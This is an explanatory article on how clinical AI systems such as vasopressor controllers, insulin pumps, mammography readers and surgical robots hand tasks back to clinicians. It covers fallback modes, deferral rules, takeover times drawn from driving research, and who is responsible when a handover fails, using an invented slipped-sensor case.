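# Handing control from clinical AI back to clinicians, and who is responsible when the handover fails

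## What does it mean for an AI system to hand control back to a clinician?

Much medical software does one part of a job, such as marking a suspicious area on a scan, and leaves the rest to a doctor or nurse. Some software does a whole job under certain conditions, such as setting a drug dose every few seconds, and depends on a person to take the job back when those conditions end. A handover is the passing of a task from an artificial intelligence (AI) system to a person, whichever of the two starts it. The takeover is the person's part of the handover, from noticing to acting.

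Hospital staff already use the word handover for the change of shift. *Technological Solutions to Improve Inpatient Handover in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* quotes the British Medical Association and the National Patient Safety Agency, which define this handover as a transfer of "professional responsibility and accountability" for a patient's care. A nurse going off shift transfers both to the colleague coming on. An AI system has neither, so it transfers only the task when it hands back a patient. Who was accountable for the patient while the system was running remains an open question.

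### What "control" covers

According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, IEC/TR 60601-4-1, a technical report on medical electrical equipment, divides autonomy into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. Clinical systems differ in how many of these they leave to the clinician.

| The system... | Who generates the option | Who selects it | Who executes it | Who monitors it |
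|---|---|---|---|---|
| informs | clinician | clinician | clinician | clinician |
| recommends | system | clinician | clinician | clinician |
| acts unless stopped | system | system, subject to a veto | system | clinician |
| acts alone | system | system | system | system, with periodic review by a clinician |

The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, which guides the wording of the billing codes American insurers use for payment, makes similar distinctions. The association's editorial panel revised it in May 2026. It deliberately leaves "AI" undefined and classifies software by its output and that output's role in care, so a simple feedback controller can count as autonomous and a sophisticated neural network as assistive.

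Software that informs supplies data without drawing a conclusion. Frank, Jarrin and colleagues (2022), in *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines*, give the example of computer-aided detection, which draws physicians' attention to something on an image that they might otherwise miss. With this kind of software, control means what it has always meant in medicine. Software that recommends (the association's autonomous Level I) produces a diagnosis or treatment that a physician must implement or reject, so the physician still controls the decision but no longer controls the options.

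When software acts unless stopped (Level II), the clinician can only veto an action before it happens. The association requires "a reasonable opportunity to negate the impending action", for instance through an alert. Level III software starts treatment by itself and continues until someone intervenes. Nobody approves each change of dose, but the association still expects a physician to review the software's performance, typically over many interventions.

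Because a single label can hide how control is divided, *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends stating separately who sets the goals, who approves high-risk actions, who can override the system and who remains accountable. For example, a doctor may set the system's goals, an engineer may choose its limits and a nurse may have the power to override it.

### How the task comes back

Sometimes the system starts the handover by issuing a takeover request, a signal for a person to take control. The lead time is the time between that signal and the point when the system can no longer do the task safely. It might be a few seconds, or a day for a scan waiting in a radiologist's queue. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, a study of European data-protection law, describes a class of "partially automated" systems that make the medical decision but request human input in certain cases.

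A clinician can also start the handover. In *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, Sriram, Abar and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype controller they built at Duke University and North Carolina State University. They expect staff to override such a machine when it loses power, when it warns of a failed component, or when the patient's pressure stays off target for any reason. They point out that intensive-care staff already do this with ventilators by disconnecting the patient and ventilating by hand, which removes the risk of an unrecognised fault in the machine.

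In a silent failure, the system keeps running but works incorrectly, and it issues no takeover request. A clinician takes over only if they realize, without being prompted, that they need to. Often they have only a weak cue, meaning a sign of failure that is faint, ambiguous or easy to explain away.

### A case: the slipped pressure sensor

Suppose that in an intensive-care unit at night, a patient in shock depends on norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. An automatic system adjusts the dose to reach a mean arterial pressure (the average over the heartbeat) of 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), the minimum that the Surviving Sepsis Campaign recommends in septic shock. One nurse is at another bed, and one doctor is on call.

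The system gets its readings from a catheter in the patient's artery. Fluid-filled tubing connects the catheter to a pressure sensor, which staff clip to a pole at the height of the patient's heart. The height matters because the fluid in the tubing has weight. Saugel, Kouz and colleagues (2020), in *How to measure blood pressure using an arterial catheter*, put the error at 7.5 mmHg for every 10 cm of difference, and a sensor below the heart reads too high. In this case the sensor slips 20 cm:

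displayed pressure = true pressure + (0.75 mmHg × 20) = 50 + 15 = 65 mmHg

The signal doesn't show whether the sensor has dropped or the patient's pressure has risen. If the sensor has dropped, the reading climbs above the target of 65 and the system lowers the dose. The patient's real pressure then falls until the display is back at 65, by which point the real pressure is 50.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this mechanism in automated industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for the changes that would have revealed it, until those changes are beyond control. She advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

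The case is invented, but its parts are plausible. The prototype that Sriram and colleagues built takes a pressure reading every five seconds and can combine three quantities to set the infusion rate: the gap between the reading and the target, the gap accumulated over time, and how fast the gap is changing. They have tested it in computer simulation, on a bench rig and in two anaesthetised pigs, but not yet in patients. They acknowledge that sensor errors in such a system lead to treatment errors.

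Misplaced sensors are common. *Errors in pressure measurements due to changes in pressure transducer levels* reports errors of 5 mmHg or more at 18.7% of data points collected during adult heart surgery. This supports the kind of error in the case, but not its size. In *INPRESS*, a 2026 German survey, only 33% of respondents knew the point on the body that marks the correct sensor height when a patient is lying flat. *A Low-power wearable acoustic device for accurate invasive arterial pressure monitoring* reports that no alarm detects a sensor at the wrong height, so staff have to watch for it. Sriram and colleagues also cite a voluntary database of 10,518 adverse events in anaesthesia. Staff attributed 27 of them to arterial pressure equipment, and six of those to a sensor at the wrong height, including one patient with unrecognised low pressure and multiple organ failure. Voluntary reports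 cannot give a rate, but they show that the accident happens when a person controls the pump.

The case has three versions, which differ only in how the task comes back.

In version A the system also receives readings from an arm cuff that inflates at intervals. The cuff reads 55, which conflicts with the sensor, so the system issues a takeover request and gives two minutes' notice before it stops adjusting the dose.

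In version B the system makes no such comparison. At a pressure of 50, the patient's heart gets too little blood and begins to fail, and the system disengages as the pressure collapses. The nurse first learns of any trouble from the disengagement alarm, so the lead time is zero.

In version C, the system issues no request and keeps running. Anyone who looks can see two signs of a problem: the dose has fallen for no reason found in the patient's treatment, and the cuff reads 55 while the main display shows 65.

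Both signs are weaker than they look. A patient who needs less norepinephrine is usually getting better, so the falling dose looks like good news. Zamith, Walker and colleagues (2025) report in *Should I Target the Blood Pressure from the Arterial Line* that differences of 5 to 15 mmHg between cuff and arterial catheter are common, with causes that include a cuff of the wrong size, shivering and stiff arteries. They suggest a structured check once the gap exceeds about 10 mmHg, and the gap here is right around that threshold. Clinicians also trust a correctly set up arterial catheter more than a cuff, so a nurse who believed the catheter here would be wrong despite following the usual rule.

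The cue could easily be even weaker. Cuffs tend to overestimate low pressures, and Zamith and colleagues cite work by Meidert and colleagues in which cuffs read an average of 13 mmHg too high in patients with low pressure. A cuff with that error would show 63 in this patient, and the disagreement would almost disappear.

The nurse can't count on an ordinary pressure alarm either. *Do higher alarm thresholds for arterial blood pressure* describes a German surgical centre where the alarm limit for low mean pressure was 60 mmHg until July 2016, then 65 for the arterial catheter and 70 for the cuff. A displayed pressure of 65 is above the older limit and equal to the newer catheter limit. A cuff reading of 55 would have set off an alarm there under either setting, so version C requires that someone has switched the cuff alarm off or set it lower.

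### Too little time, too little to go on

In version A the nurse knows that something is wrong and has to hurry. The nurse must leave the other patient, cross the room, find out which of two readings is false and correct the dose. The drug then takes time to work. In one pig undergoing major surgery, the prototype built by Sriram and colleagues took an average of 2.25 minutes to come within range of the target when using norepinephrine to raise blood pressure by more than 15 mmHg. Adjusting the drug by hand is slower. The same paper cites intensive-care nurses who followed detailed instructions and needed a median of 32 minutes to reach their goals. The patient's pressure is already 50 when the request sounds, and the two minutes of notice measure only how long the system will keep adjusting the dose, not how long he can wait.

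Haste also lowers the quality of the decision. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually run plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over quickly from an automatic system has had no such preparation and acts on what she called "minimum information".

Version C has no visible deadline. It might run for an hour, long enough for someone to check the height of the sensor, but no one has a reason to. A longer notice period would help the nurse in version A but not in version C, which gives no notice. A louder alarm would not help in version B, where the nurse already knows but has no time left. Evidence that clinicians respond quickly to a clear alarm is therefore little guide to whether they would catch a silent failure, and evidence that they are good at spotting odd readings does not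 show that they can act on them in two minutes.

The difficulties overlap. In version C, each minute that nobody notices the signs leaves one minute less for repair, and if this goes on long enough, version C becomes version B.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

If the patient dies, people who ask who was responsible may mean different things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), written by computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers at the University of York, builds on the work of the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to distinguish four senses of the word.

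Causal responsibility is the broadest kind, since it requires only being one cause among several. Porter and colleagues suggest testing whether something was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. Machines and events can meet this test as well as people, and the slipped sensor and the controller both do. NHS England has advised patient-safety investigators to avoid the word "cause" altogether because it is associated with blame. Porter and colleagues think this worry is overstated. Causing a harm is necessary for being to blame for it, but far from sufficient.

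Role-responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position, such as the nurse's task of watching the patient. An AI system can have tasks but, on their account, not duties, because it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent. Moral responsibility is what people usually mean by blame, and it depends among other things on what a person knew and could have done. Legal liability means that a court can punish someone or make them pay. Negligence is the most common route to compensation in English-speaking countries. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of a kind the duty covers. Under vicarious liability, an employer can also be liable for an employee's negligence.

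These senses of responsibility can apply to different people. In one hypothetical case, a nurse starts an infusion pump and it delivers ten times the intended dose because its drug library holds a wrong concentration. The nurse is causally responsible, since starting the pump was one of the causes of the harm. Checking the library was a pharmacist's job, but the pharmacist was on approved leave. A manager knew that nobody was covering and kept the pumps in use anyway. Most people would blame the manager, whose decision was also one of the causes. The hospital, as the manager's employer, pays the compensation. A report that named the nurse as "responsible" would be accurate in the causal sense but badly misleading in the others.

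Role responsibility needs to be settled first for handovers, because a hospital assigns it before anything has gone wrong. Porter and colleagues ask that a role be clearly stated, suited to its context, free of conflict with the person's other duties, and achievable with the support available. Their example of an unachievable role is having to take over an automated vehicle instantaneously. In Version B, a nurse has to take over just as quickly while looking after someone else.

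## Which clinical AI systems hand work back, and by what rule?

A hospital can only give someone a takeover role they can carry out if it knows what triggers the handover, who receives it, how long that person has to respond, and what happens to the patient if nobody comes. When a drug pump hands back control, the patient's condition is changing by the minute, whereas an image that an image reader hands back will look the same tomorrow.

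### Devices that measure and dose

A physiologic closed-loop device repeatedly measures something about the patient, compares it with a target and adjusts the treatment. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* distinguishes this from the automation inside most medical machines, which regulates the machine rather than the patient. For example, a ventilator with ordinary automation holds oxygen at the percentage a doctor chose, while a physiologic closed-loop ventilator changes that percentage until the patient's blood oxygen reaches a target.

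The case for letting such devices work alone is fairly good for blood pressure. Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings*, pooled randomised trials comparing automatic with manual dosing. In five trials with 176 patients, the automatic systems kept pressure in the target range for 34 percentage points more of the time and cut the time spent at low pressure by 18 points. The trials were too small to show whether patients came to less harm. Most also followed each patient only for a single operation or for two to four hours afterwards, so they were unlikely to capture a rare failure, let alone show how well staff coped with it.

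The US FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) defines a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. The definition comes from IEC 60601-1-10, a standard that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2007) wrote to cover many kinds of controller, including neural networks. The IEC is preparing a second edition.

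In the guidance's example, a drug pump's sensor comes loose. The pump alerts the user and keeps delivering the drug at a preset rate, without feedback. Its screen should show why the mode changed, how much drug the patient has received, the recent vital signs and how to fix the problem. If the user later restarts automatic control, the device should prompt them to enter the treatment they gave by hand, so that its dose limits still apply.

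Falling back to a preset rate is sensible when a sensor falls off, because the patient keeps getting the drug until someone arrives. It helps much less with the slipped blood-pressure sensor described earlier. That sensor still sends a plausible signal from the wrong height, so the device detects no fault and does not switch to the preset rate. If something else triggers the fallback and the preset rate is the last one used, the pump keeps delivering a dose that is already too low because of the false reading.

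Felippe, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, are more optimistic and consider such errors typically detectable through waveform checks and standard care of the line. Care of the line would catch a wrong sensor height if it includes checking the height. Waveform checks probably would not, because a wrong height shifts the whole pressure curve up or down without changing its shape.

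In its non-binding guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to consider users' reaction time and to verify that users can do what the fallback requires of them. It lets manufacturers decide how many seconds to allow the clinician, and they will find little published evidence to base that number on. Felippe and colleagues report that studies often describe takeover times in words rather than measuring them. They do give a figure for the drug's delay, reporting that a change in a norepinephrine infusion takes three to five minutes to affect blood pressure.

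Handovers are not always rare. The same review describes an early controller that switched a drug on and off based on arm-cuff readings. Staff had to interrupt it in 7 of 60 patients, mostly because shivering spoiled the measurements. The review recommends that cuff-based systems notify the clinician after two missed readings in a row.

A device can also issue a takeover request before anything breaks. The FDA guidance suggests a warning when the pump has run at its maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching the target. It also recommends showing the dose over time, with alarms if necessary. A rising dose may be the only sign of a patient's decline when the controller masks it in the way Bainbridge described.

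In anaesthesia, some devices adjust the drug dose according to the brain's electrical activity. The surgeon's electric cautery can disturb that signal, but the person who takes over is usually already in the room and can respond quickly. Anaesthetic drugs also lower blood pressure, so if a second controller is correcting the pressure, one fault could return both tasks to the anaesthetist at once. Ventilators that adjust oxygen often rely on a pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen through the skin. Its readings can become less accurate as blood oxygen falls, which is when the patient most needs the controller to be right.

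Insulin pumps hand control to the patient or a parent, either of whom may be asleep. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which the FDA approved in 2016, does this in two stages. If the glucose sensor stops giving usable readings, or the pump has delivered its minimum or maximum dose for too long, the pump switches to a fixed rate based on the wearer's past insulin use. If nobody resolves the problem within 90 minutes, it leaves automatic mode and returns to the rates programmed for manual use. The wearer still gets insulin, but the pump no longer adjusts the dose to their glucose level.

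### Image readers and the deferral rule

An image reader can use a different kind of rule, because it can compare its own likely error with the clinician's. It starts with a confidence score, for instance a 3% chance that a mammogram shows cancer. The score must be calibrated, meaning that about 3 in every 100 scans with that score do show cancer. The system reports the scan itself if the score falls in a range where it does well, and defers to a radiologist if it doesn't. The thresholds between these ranges come from one comparison:

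defer when AI's expected loss > clinician's expected loss + cost of handing over

Expected loss is the probability of each possible error multiplied by the harm it does. Suppose that a missed cancer costs 100 units and an unnecessary recall for further tests costs 4. With a probability of cancer *p*, the losses are:

AI reports "normal": 100 × *p*

AI recalls the patient: 4 × (1 − *p*)

clinician: 100 × *p* × miss rate + 4 × (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate

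The AI takes whichever of its two options has the lower expected loss. Suppose that an unhurried radiologist misses 10% of cancers and recalls 5% of healthy patients, and that handing over a scan adds 0.5 to the loss for staff time. For a scan with a 3% chance of cancer, the AI's best option is to report it as normal, with an expected loss of 3.00. The radiologist's expected loss is 0.30 + 0.19 = 0.49, or 0.99 including the handover, so the AI should defer because 0.99 is lower than 3.00.

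A rushed radiologist might miss 30% of cancers and recall 15% of healthy patients. Interrupting this radiologist also carries a higher penalty, say 2 units, because other patients are waiting. All these figures are invented to illustrate the rule.

| Chance of cancer | AI's expected loss | Unhurried clinician, with handover cost | Rushed clinician, with handover cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.20 (reports normal) | 0.72: AI keeps the scan | 2.66: AI keeps the scan |
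| 3% | 3.00 (reports normal) | 0.99: AI defers | 3.48: AI keeps the scan |
| 10% | 3.60 (recalls) | 1.68: AI defers | 5.54: AI keeps the scan |

When the radiologist is unhurried, the AI defers every scan with a chance of cancer between about 0.8% and 24%. When the radiologist is rushed, that range shrinks to between 3.7% and 4.2%, and almost nothing goes to a human. The AI stops deferring the 3% scan because the penalty for interrupting the radiologist rises. The drop in the radiologist's accuracy would not be enough on its own, since the total would be only 1.98 if that penalty had stayed at 0.5.

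The formula is working correctly here, but the expected loss for the patient with the 3% scan has tripled because the department is busy. A threshold fixed on the assumption of unhurried readers would still send this scan to the rushed radiologist, whose errors carry an expected loss of 1.48. That is safer for this patient than the AI's 3.00, but the interruption adds 2 units of loss for the patients who are waiting, which brings the total to 3.48. Unlike a patient on norepinephrine, a scan can usually wait until a rested radiologist is free. Adding that option to the formula would often give a lower total loss than either of the other two.

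Deferral also catches errors only when the model's confidence is low. If a new scanner produces images that the model misreads with high confidence, the score stays outside the deferral range, and the system keeps the case without alerting a clinician to the error.

In medical imaging, two retrospective studies established the method of letting an AI decide the cases it is confident about and refer the rest to a radiologist. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) describes a version called decision referral, which was developed and tested on nearly 1.2 million examinations from the German screening programme. The AI alone was less accurate than the average radiologist. But at a confidence setting where the AI decided 63% of the examinations, the combination beat the unaided radiologist by 2.6 percentage points in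 sensitivity (the share of cancers found) and 1.0 point in specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared).

The worked example has a weakness: it gives the radiologist the same error rates on every scan. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with CoDoC, a system that learns from past cases for which it has the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. Without seeing the images, CoDoC estimates at which AI scores clinicians do better than the AI. On British mammography data, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers with arbitration, at the same rate of missed cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%.

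Both studies used old cases and the readings that radiologists had made of them during routine work. A radiologist reading the scans that an AI deferred would see mostly difficult cases and would know that the AI had been unsure about each one. Either of these differences could change how well the radiologist reads.

Researchers running later studies in live screening have been more cautious about leaving the radiologist out. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed more than 460,000 women at 12 German sites. Radiologists chose whether to use a system that marked some examinations as normal and alerted them if they had cleared one it rated highly suspicious. With the system, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women.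 The alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists chose when to use the system, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one, although the researchers adjusted for known differences.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomised about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI sent higher-risk examinations to two radiologists and the others to one. In the trial's final report, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted the cancers found between screening rounds, which include those the readers missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, enough to show that the AI-supported method was no worse. An earlier analysis of the trial found 44% fewer screen readings with AI.

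In both programmes, a radiologist still looked at every examination. The results support using AI to decide how much human attention a scan gets. They are much weaker evidence for having no human look at a scan, which is the step that saves most of the work in decision referral and CoDoC.

### Surgical robots

Few surgical robots yet do enough on their own to have work to hand back. Prat, Francos and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of need technology and culture driving the era of physical AI*, report that most FDA-cleared robots are at level 1 on an autonomy scale from 0 to 5. At that level, the surgeon makes every movement and the robot steadies it or keeps it out of forbidden areas. About 6% reach level 3, conditional autonomy, where the robot proposes several plans based on preoperative scans, carries out the one the surgeon approves and adjusts it without further approval. No commercial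 system has reached level 4 or 5.

Conditions other than a failed component can also trigger a handover. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends that a clinical robot slow down, stop or return control when its confidence falls, its sensors disagree, the patient shows discomfort or the task moves outside its set limits. The surgeon who receives control is normally present but has been watching rather than operating, and may have only seconds to respond.

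If nobody responds, the robot can stop moving, but whether that is a safe fallback state depends on when it stops. A surgeon can return to a hole drilled partway through bone, but a patient with a bleeding vessel keeps losing blood while the robot is stopped.

### Agents that work for days

An agent working through health records might track overdue test results, order repeat tests and draft letters over a week or more. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026) describes a comparable prototype that monitors orthodontic patients, refines their treatment plans and prepares new aligners for manufacture. It passes exceptions to a clinician, who also reviews its work at set checkpoints.

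A clinician may have days to respond to an agent's request, unlike when taking over a pump. But the request often arrives in a crowded inbox, and the clinician has to work out what the agent did and what information it used. If nobody replies, the agent can pause, but this is harmless only if the patient can wait for the next step, such as a repeat blood test that won't be done until someone approves it.

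Long tasks also weaken the deferral rule. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps, has a 99% chance of getting each one right, and defers only when its confidence in a step drops below 95%. It will never defer, yet if the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 steps are right is only 0.99^40, or about 67%. About one task in three will contain a mistake, and later steps may already have built on it by the time a clinician looks. A confidence threshold for the whole task would catch this accumulated risk, as would a compulsory check before any step that is hard to undo.

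### What a level number leaves out

Autonomy scales are meant to show clinicians how closely to supervise a system. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* uses a scale from 0 to 5 for surgical robots, and Shujaat proposes another for dental AI. The second scale also runs from 0 to 5, but the two match poorly.

| Level | Surgical scale | Dental scale | Clinician's duty on the dental scale |
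|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | Human-controlled | Do the work |
| 1 | Robot assistance | Assistive | Supervise continuously |
| 2 | Task-level autonomy | Advisory | Approve or reject each recommendation |
| 3 | Supervised autonomy | Conditional autonomy | Monitor and interrupt if necessary |
| 4 | High-level autonomy | High autonomy | Review at checkpoints and handle exceptions |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Full operational autonomy | Review afterwards |

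At level 2 a surgical robot carries out part of an operation, while a dental system only makes recommendations. The surgical scale requires supervision at this level because the surgeon has to recognise and deal with anything that goes wrong. From level 3 the robot must recognise unexpected events itself, then either resolve them or send a handover request. On the dental scale, the software first acts on the patient at level 3, and the dentist must keep watching. Shujaat names the dentist's failure to step in as the main risk at that level. A surgeon at level 3 could therefore argue that the robot should have noticed the problem, but a dentist could not make that argument about the software. In road vehicles, a driver is allowed to stop monitoring at level 3.

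The dental scale is one author's proposal, and nobody has yet tested it in practice. It makes one useful correction by rating each function instead of the whole device, since a single product may find a lesion at one level and plan the treatment at another. Shujaat also wants the rating to account for whether a mistake can be reversed, because a dentist can revise a series of aligners but can't put back bone that a robot has removed.

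*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* adds separate scores for the surroundings and for the task. Without them, a robot that moves pegs on a plastic training board could earn the same level as one that stops a bleed in living tissue.

Even these additions don't cover lead time or what the machine does when nobody answers. All three versions of the blood-pressure controller described earlier would get the same level, although only one gives the nurse any notice.

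## How long do people need to take back control, and how well do they then perform?

To take over from an AI system, a clinician has to notice that something has happened, turn away from whatever they were doing, understand the situation, decide on a response and carry it out. Then they have to wait for it to work. The patient escapes harm only if all of this fits into the time available:

notice + reorient + understand + decide + act + wait for effect < time until harm

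The time clinicians need to take back control and the time until harm both start at the same moment, such as when an alarm sounds. The time until harm depends on the patient, not on how much notice the machine gives.

### Timing version B

In version B of the blood-pressure case, the controller disengaged without warning as the patient's pressure collapsed, while the nurse was at another bed. The times below are invented except for the last, which is three minutes, the low end of the three to five minutes that Felippe and colleagues give for norepinephrine to act.

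| Stage | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The nurse hears the alarm and works out which bed it is | 5 |
| Reorient | The nurse makes the other patient safe and walks over | 25 |
| Understand | The nurse compares the two pressure readings and sees that the low one is real | 40 |
| Decide | The nurse settles on raising the dose by hand | 10 |
| Act | The nurse switches the pump to manual and sets a new rate | 20 |
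| Wait for effect | The drug raises the pressure | 180 |
| Total | | 280 |

Suppose the patient's heart can tolerate this pressure for another four minutes (240 seconds), which is also an invented number. The nurse changes the dose within 100 seconds, which is quick, but the pressure recovers 40 seconds too late. A nurse already at the bedside would save the 30 seconds of noticing and walking, but the pressure would still recover 10 seconds too late. If the drug needs five minutes to work, even an instant reaction would be too late.

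People overlap these stages, for instance by thinking while they walk, so adding them up slightly overstates the total, but this matters little because the drug alone takes up 180 of the 240 seconds. Sounding the alarm one minute earlier would help more than a faster nurse, because the patient would have 300 seconds and the takeover would take 280. A syringe of a faster-acting drug might also save the patient, if someone has prepared one and the nurse has the authority to give it.

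### What researchers have timed in cars

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of how quickly drivers take back control from automated cars. The studies had 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, measured from the takeover request, or from the hazard itself if the car gave no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

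That average covers 520 experimental conditions, whose own averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures the spread between those condition averages, not the spread between individual drivers, which a safety engineer would want to know.

Where a study compared two conditions directly, Zhang and colleagues could isolate what had changed the time.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
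|---|---|
| More time available, rather than less | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, rather than not | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, rather than alert* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic, rather than none* | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task, rather than no task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover, rather than first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound, rather than by a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

*Five or fewer studies.

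Handheld devices seem to slow drivers mostly because they have to move their hands back to the wheel. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which this movement took longer than perceiving and processing the signal. A nurse halfway through changing a dressing at another bed has to move farther than a driver does.

Drivers also took longer to take back control when they had more time to do it. Zhang and colleagues explain that people don't always respond as fast as they can. A driver with time to spare checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat before taking the wheel. In one experiment, drivers given a 60-second countdown took an average of 19.8 seconds, though they may not have needed all that time. An average of two seconds in an emergency also doesn't show that two seconds is enough to drive safely.

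Practice probably shortened the pooled takeover times. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, and drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over. Someone facing a rare fault in a medical device may well be doing so for the first time.

Newer experiments still keep the automated phase short. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a simulator study of adaptive lead times at Delft University of Technology, the car had been driving itself for only 30 to 60 seconds when participants were asked to take over. They had practised for ten minutes and were doing a memory task when the request came, with the car travelling at 100 km/h and seven seconds from a collision. A nurse, by contrast, may have left a pump running unattended for hours. Zhang and colleagues could not estimate how a long automated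 phase affects takeover time, because the studies often did not record its length.

### The slowest responses decide the risk

The average time people need to take back control is a poor basis for a lead time, because anyone slower than average will run out of time. In an invented example, a pump hands control back to a nurse 100 times. The nurse has control after 40 seconds in 90 cases, after 100 seconds in nine cases, and after 600 seconds in one case, because the nurse was helping to move a patient to another floor. The average is 51 seconds, but a lead time of that length would be too short in 10 of the 100 cases. Doubling it to 102 seconds would still leave one failure in 100, or three or four a year if the pump hands back control once a night.

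If the manufacturer then improves the alarm and cuts ten seconds from each of the 90 ordinary responses, the average falls to 42 seconds, but the nurse on the other floor still takes ten minutes. That case requires either a second person or a pump that can keep the patient safe until someone comes.

Published averages also leave out some of the worst results. Zhang and colleagues point out that a driver who never reacts has no takeover time and so isn't counted in the mean. They add that accidents may come from extremes beyond the 99.999th percentile, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their analysis can't be used to set a safe time budget. It does suggest that conditions with slower average takeovers are more worrying, because they also tended to have a wider spread between drivers (a correlation of 0.82).

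In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton had 26 drivers read a newspaper or watch the system, then take over when there was no emergency. Later researchers quote a range of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for non-critical takeovers like these. Eriksson and Stanton argued that researchers had given up designing for the whole range of drivers and were working from means and medians.

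### A fast takeover can still be a bad one

Most of these timings stop when the driver first touches a control, and at that point the driver may have little idea of what is going on. Zhang and colleagues note that in several experiments with short warnings or high mental workload, drivers responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering violently. *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, a simulator study by Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, uses a stricter end point, the moment when a driver has full physical and cognitive control. That is also the moment that matters for a patient, because a nurse who silences the alarm and puts a hand on the pump has not yet taken over.

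*Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in Budapest that tried to measure the difference. The researchers turned the surgeon's console of a da Vinci surgical robot into a driving simulator. The console suited them because its operator can see the scene only with their head inside it, and a sensor detects whether the head is there. Fifteen licensed drivers kept their heads out and typed a text message while the simulated car drove itself. After 40 to 60 seconds, an alarm sounded and the car gave up control. In two of the four scenarios, a pedestrian had stepped into the road three seconds ahead, while in the other two the pedestrian was on the pavement and the alarm was false.

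Reaction speed made no measurable difference to whether drivers crashed. They first moved a control after an average of 2.82 seconds in the runs that ended in a collision and 2.70 seconds in the others. After each run, drivers also answered questions about the scene to measure their situation awareness, meaning how well a person knows what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. Drivers with higher scores had clearly fewer collisions in the last two scenarios (correlations of about −0.6), but over all the runs the link was weak and could have been chance (p = 0.078).

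Levendovics and colleagues conclude that understanding the situation is the decisive factor. They may well be right, but their experiment is a weak test of that conclusion. Drivers facing a real hazard had three seconds' warning and first responded at about 2.8 seconds, which left little room for the faster ones to do better. Drivers answered the questions after the event, when a crash could have affected their answers, and the questions differed between scenarios. Although the console came from an operating theatre, the task was driving, so the results don't show how a surgeon would take over from a robot.

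The false alarms are more relevant to medicine. Collisions increased in the scenario that combined a false alarm with an oncoming car, where the safest response was to carry on. After the two false alarms, 73% and 60% of drivers recognised that the automation had caused the emergency, while the rest had taken control without realising this.

### Bainbridge's argument about practice

Bainbridge gave the classic account of why takeovers go badly even when the operator is experienced. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, including the moments when the process behaves in a way nobody planned for. The operator also stops doing the routine work that taught them how the process behaves. She argued that someone taking over in an emergency needs above-average skill and a below-average workload, but automation tends to produce the opposite.

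The finer points of manual skill fade first, such as judging how large an adjustment to make and when. A practised operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few actions. Bainbridge warned that after a long period of only watching, the same operator may control the process like a novice, whose adjustments send it swinging above and below the target.

Norepinephrine is hard to adjust by hand without recent practice. A nurse who hasn't done it for months raises the dose, sees no change for three minutes and raises it again. Then both increases take effect and blood pressure overshoots. The nurse has to work out whether the high reading comes from the patient, the sensor or the two dose increases. Bainbridge described the same confusion in plant operators, who could not tell a fault in the process from their own misjudged correction.

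Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of staff would lack those skills. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about young doctors, who may never learn a skill if an AI system has always done the task for them.

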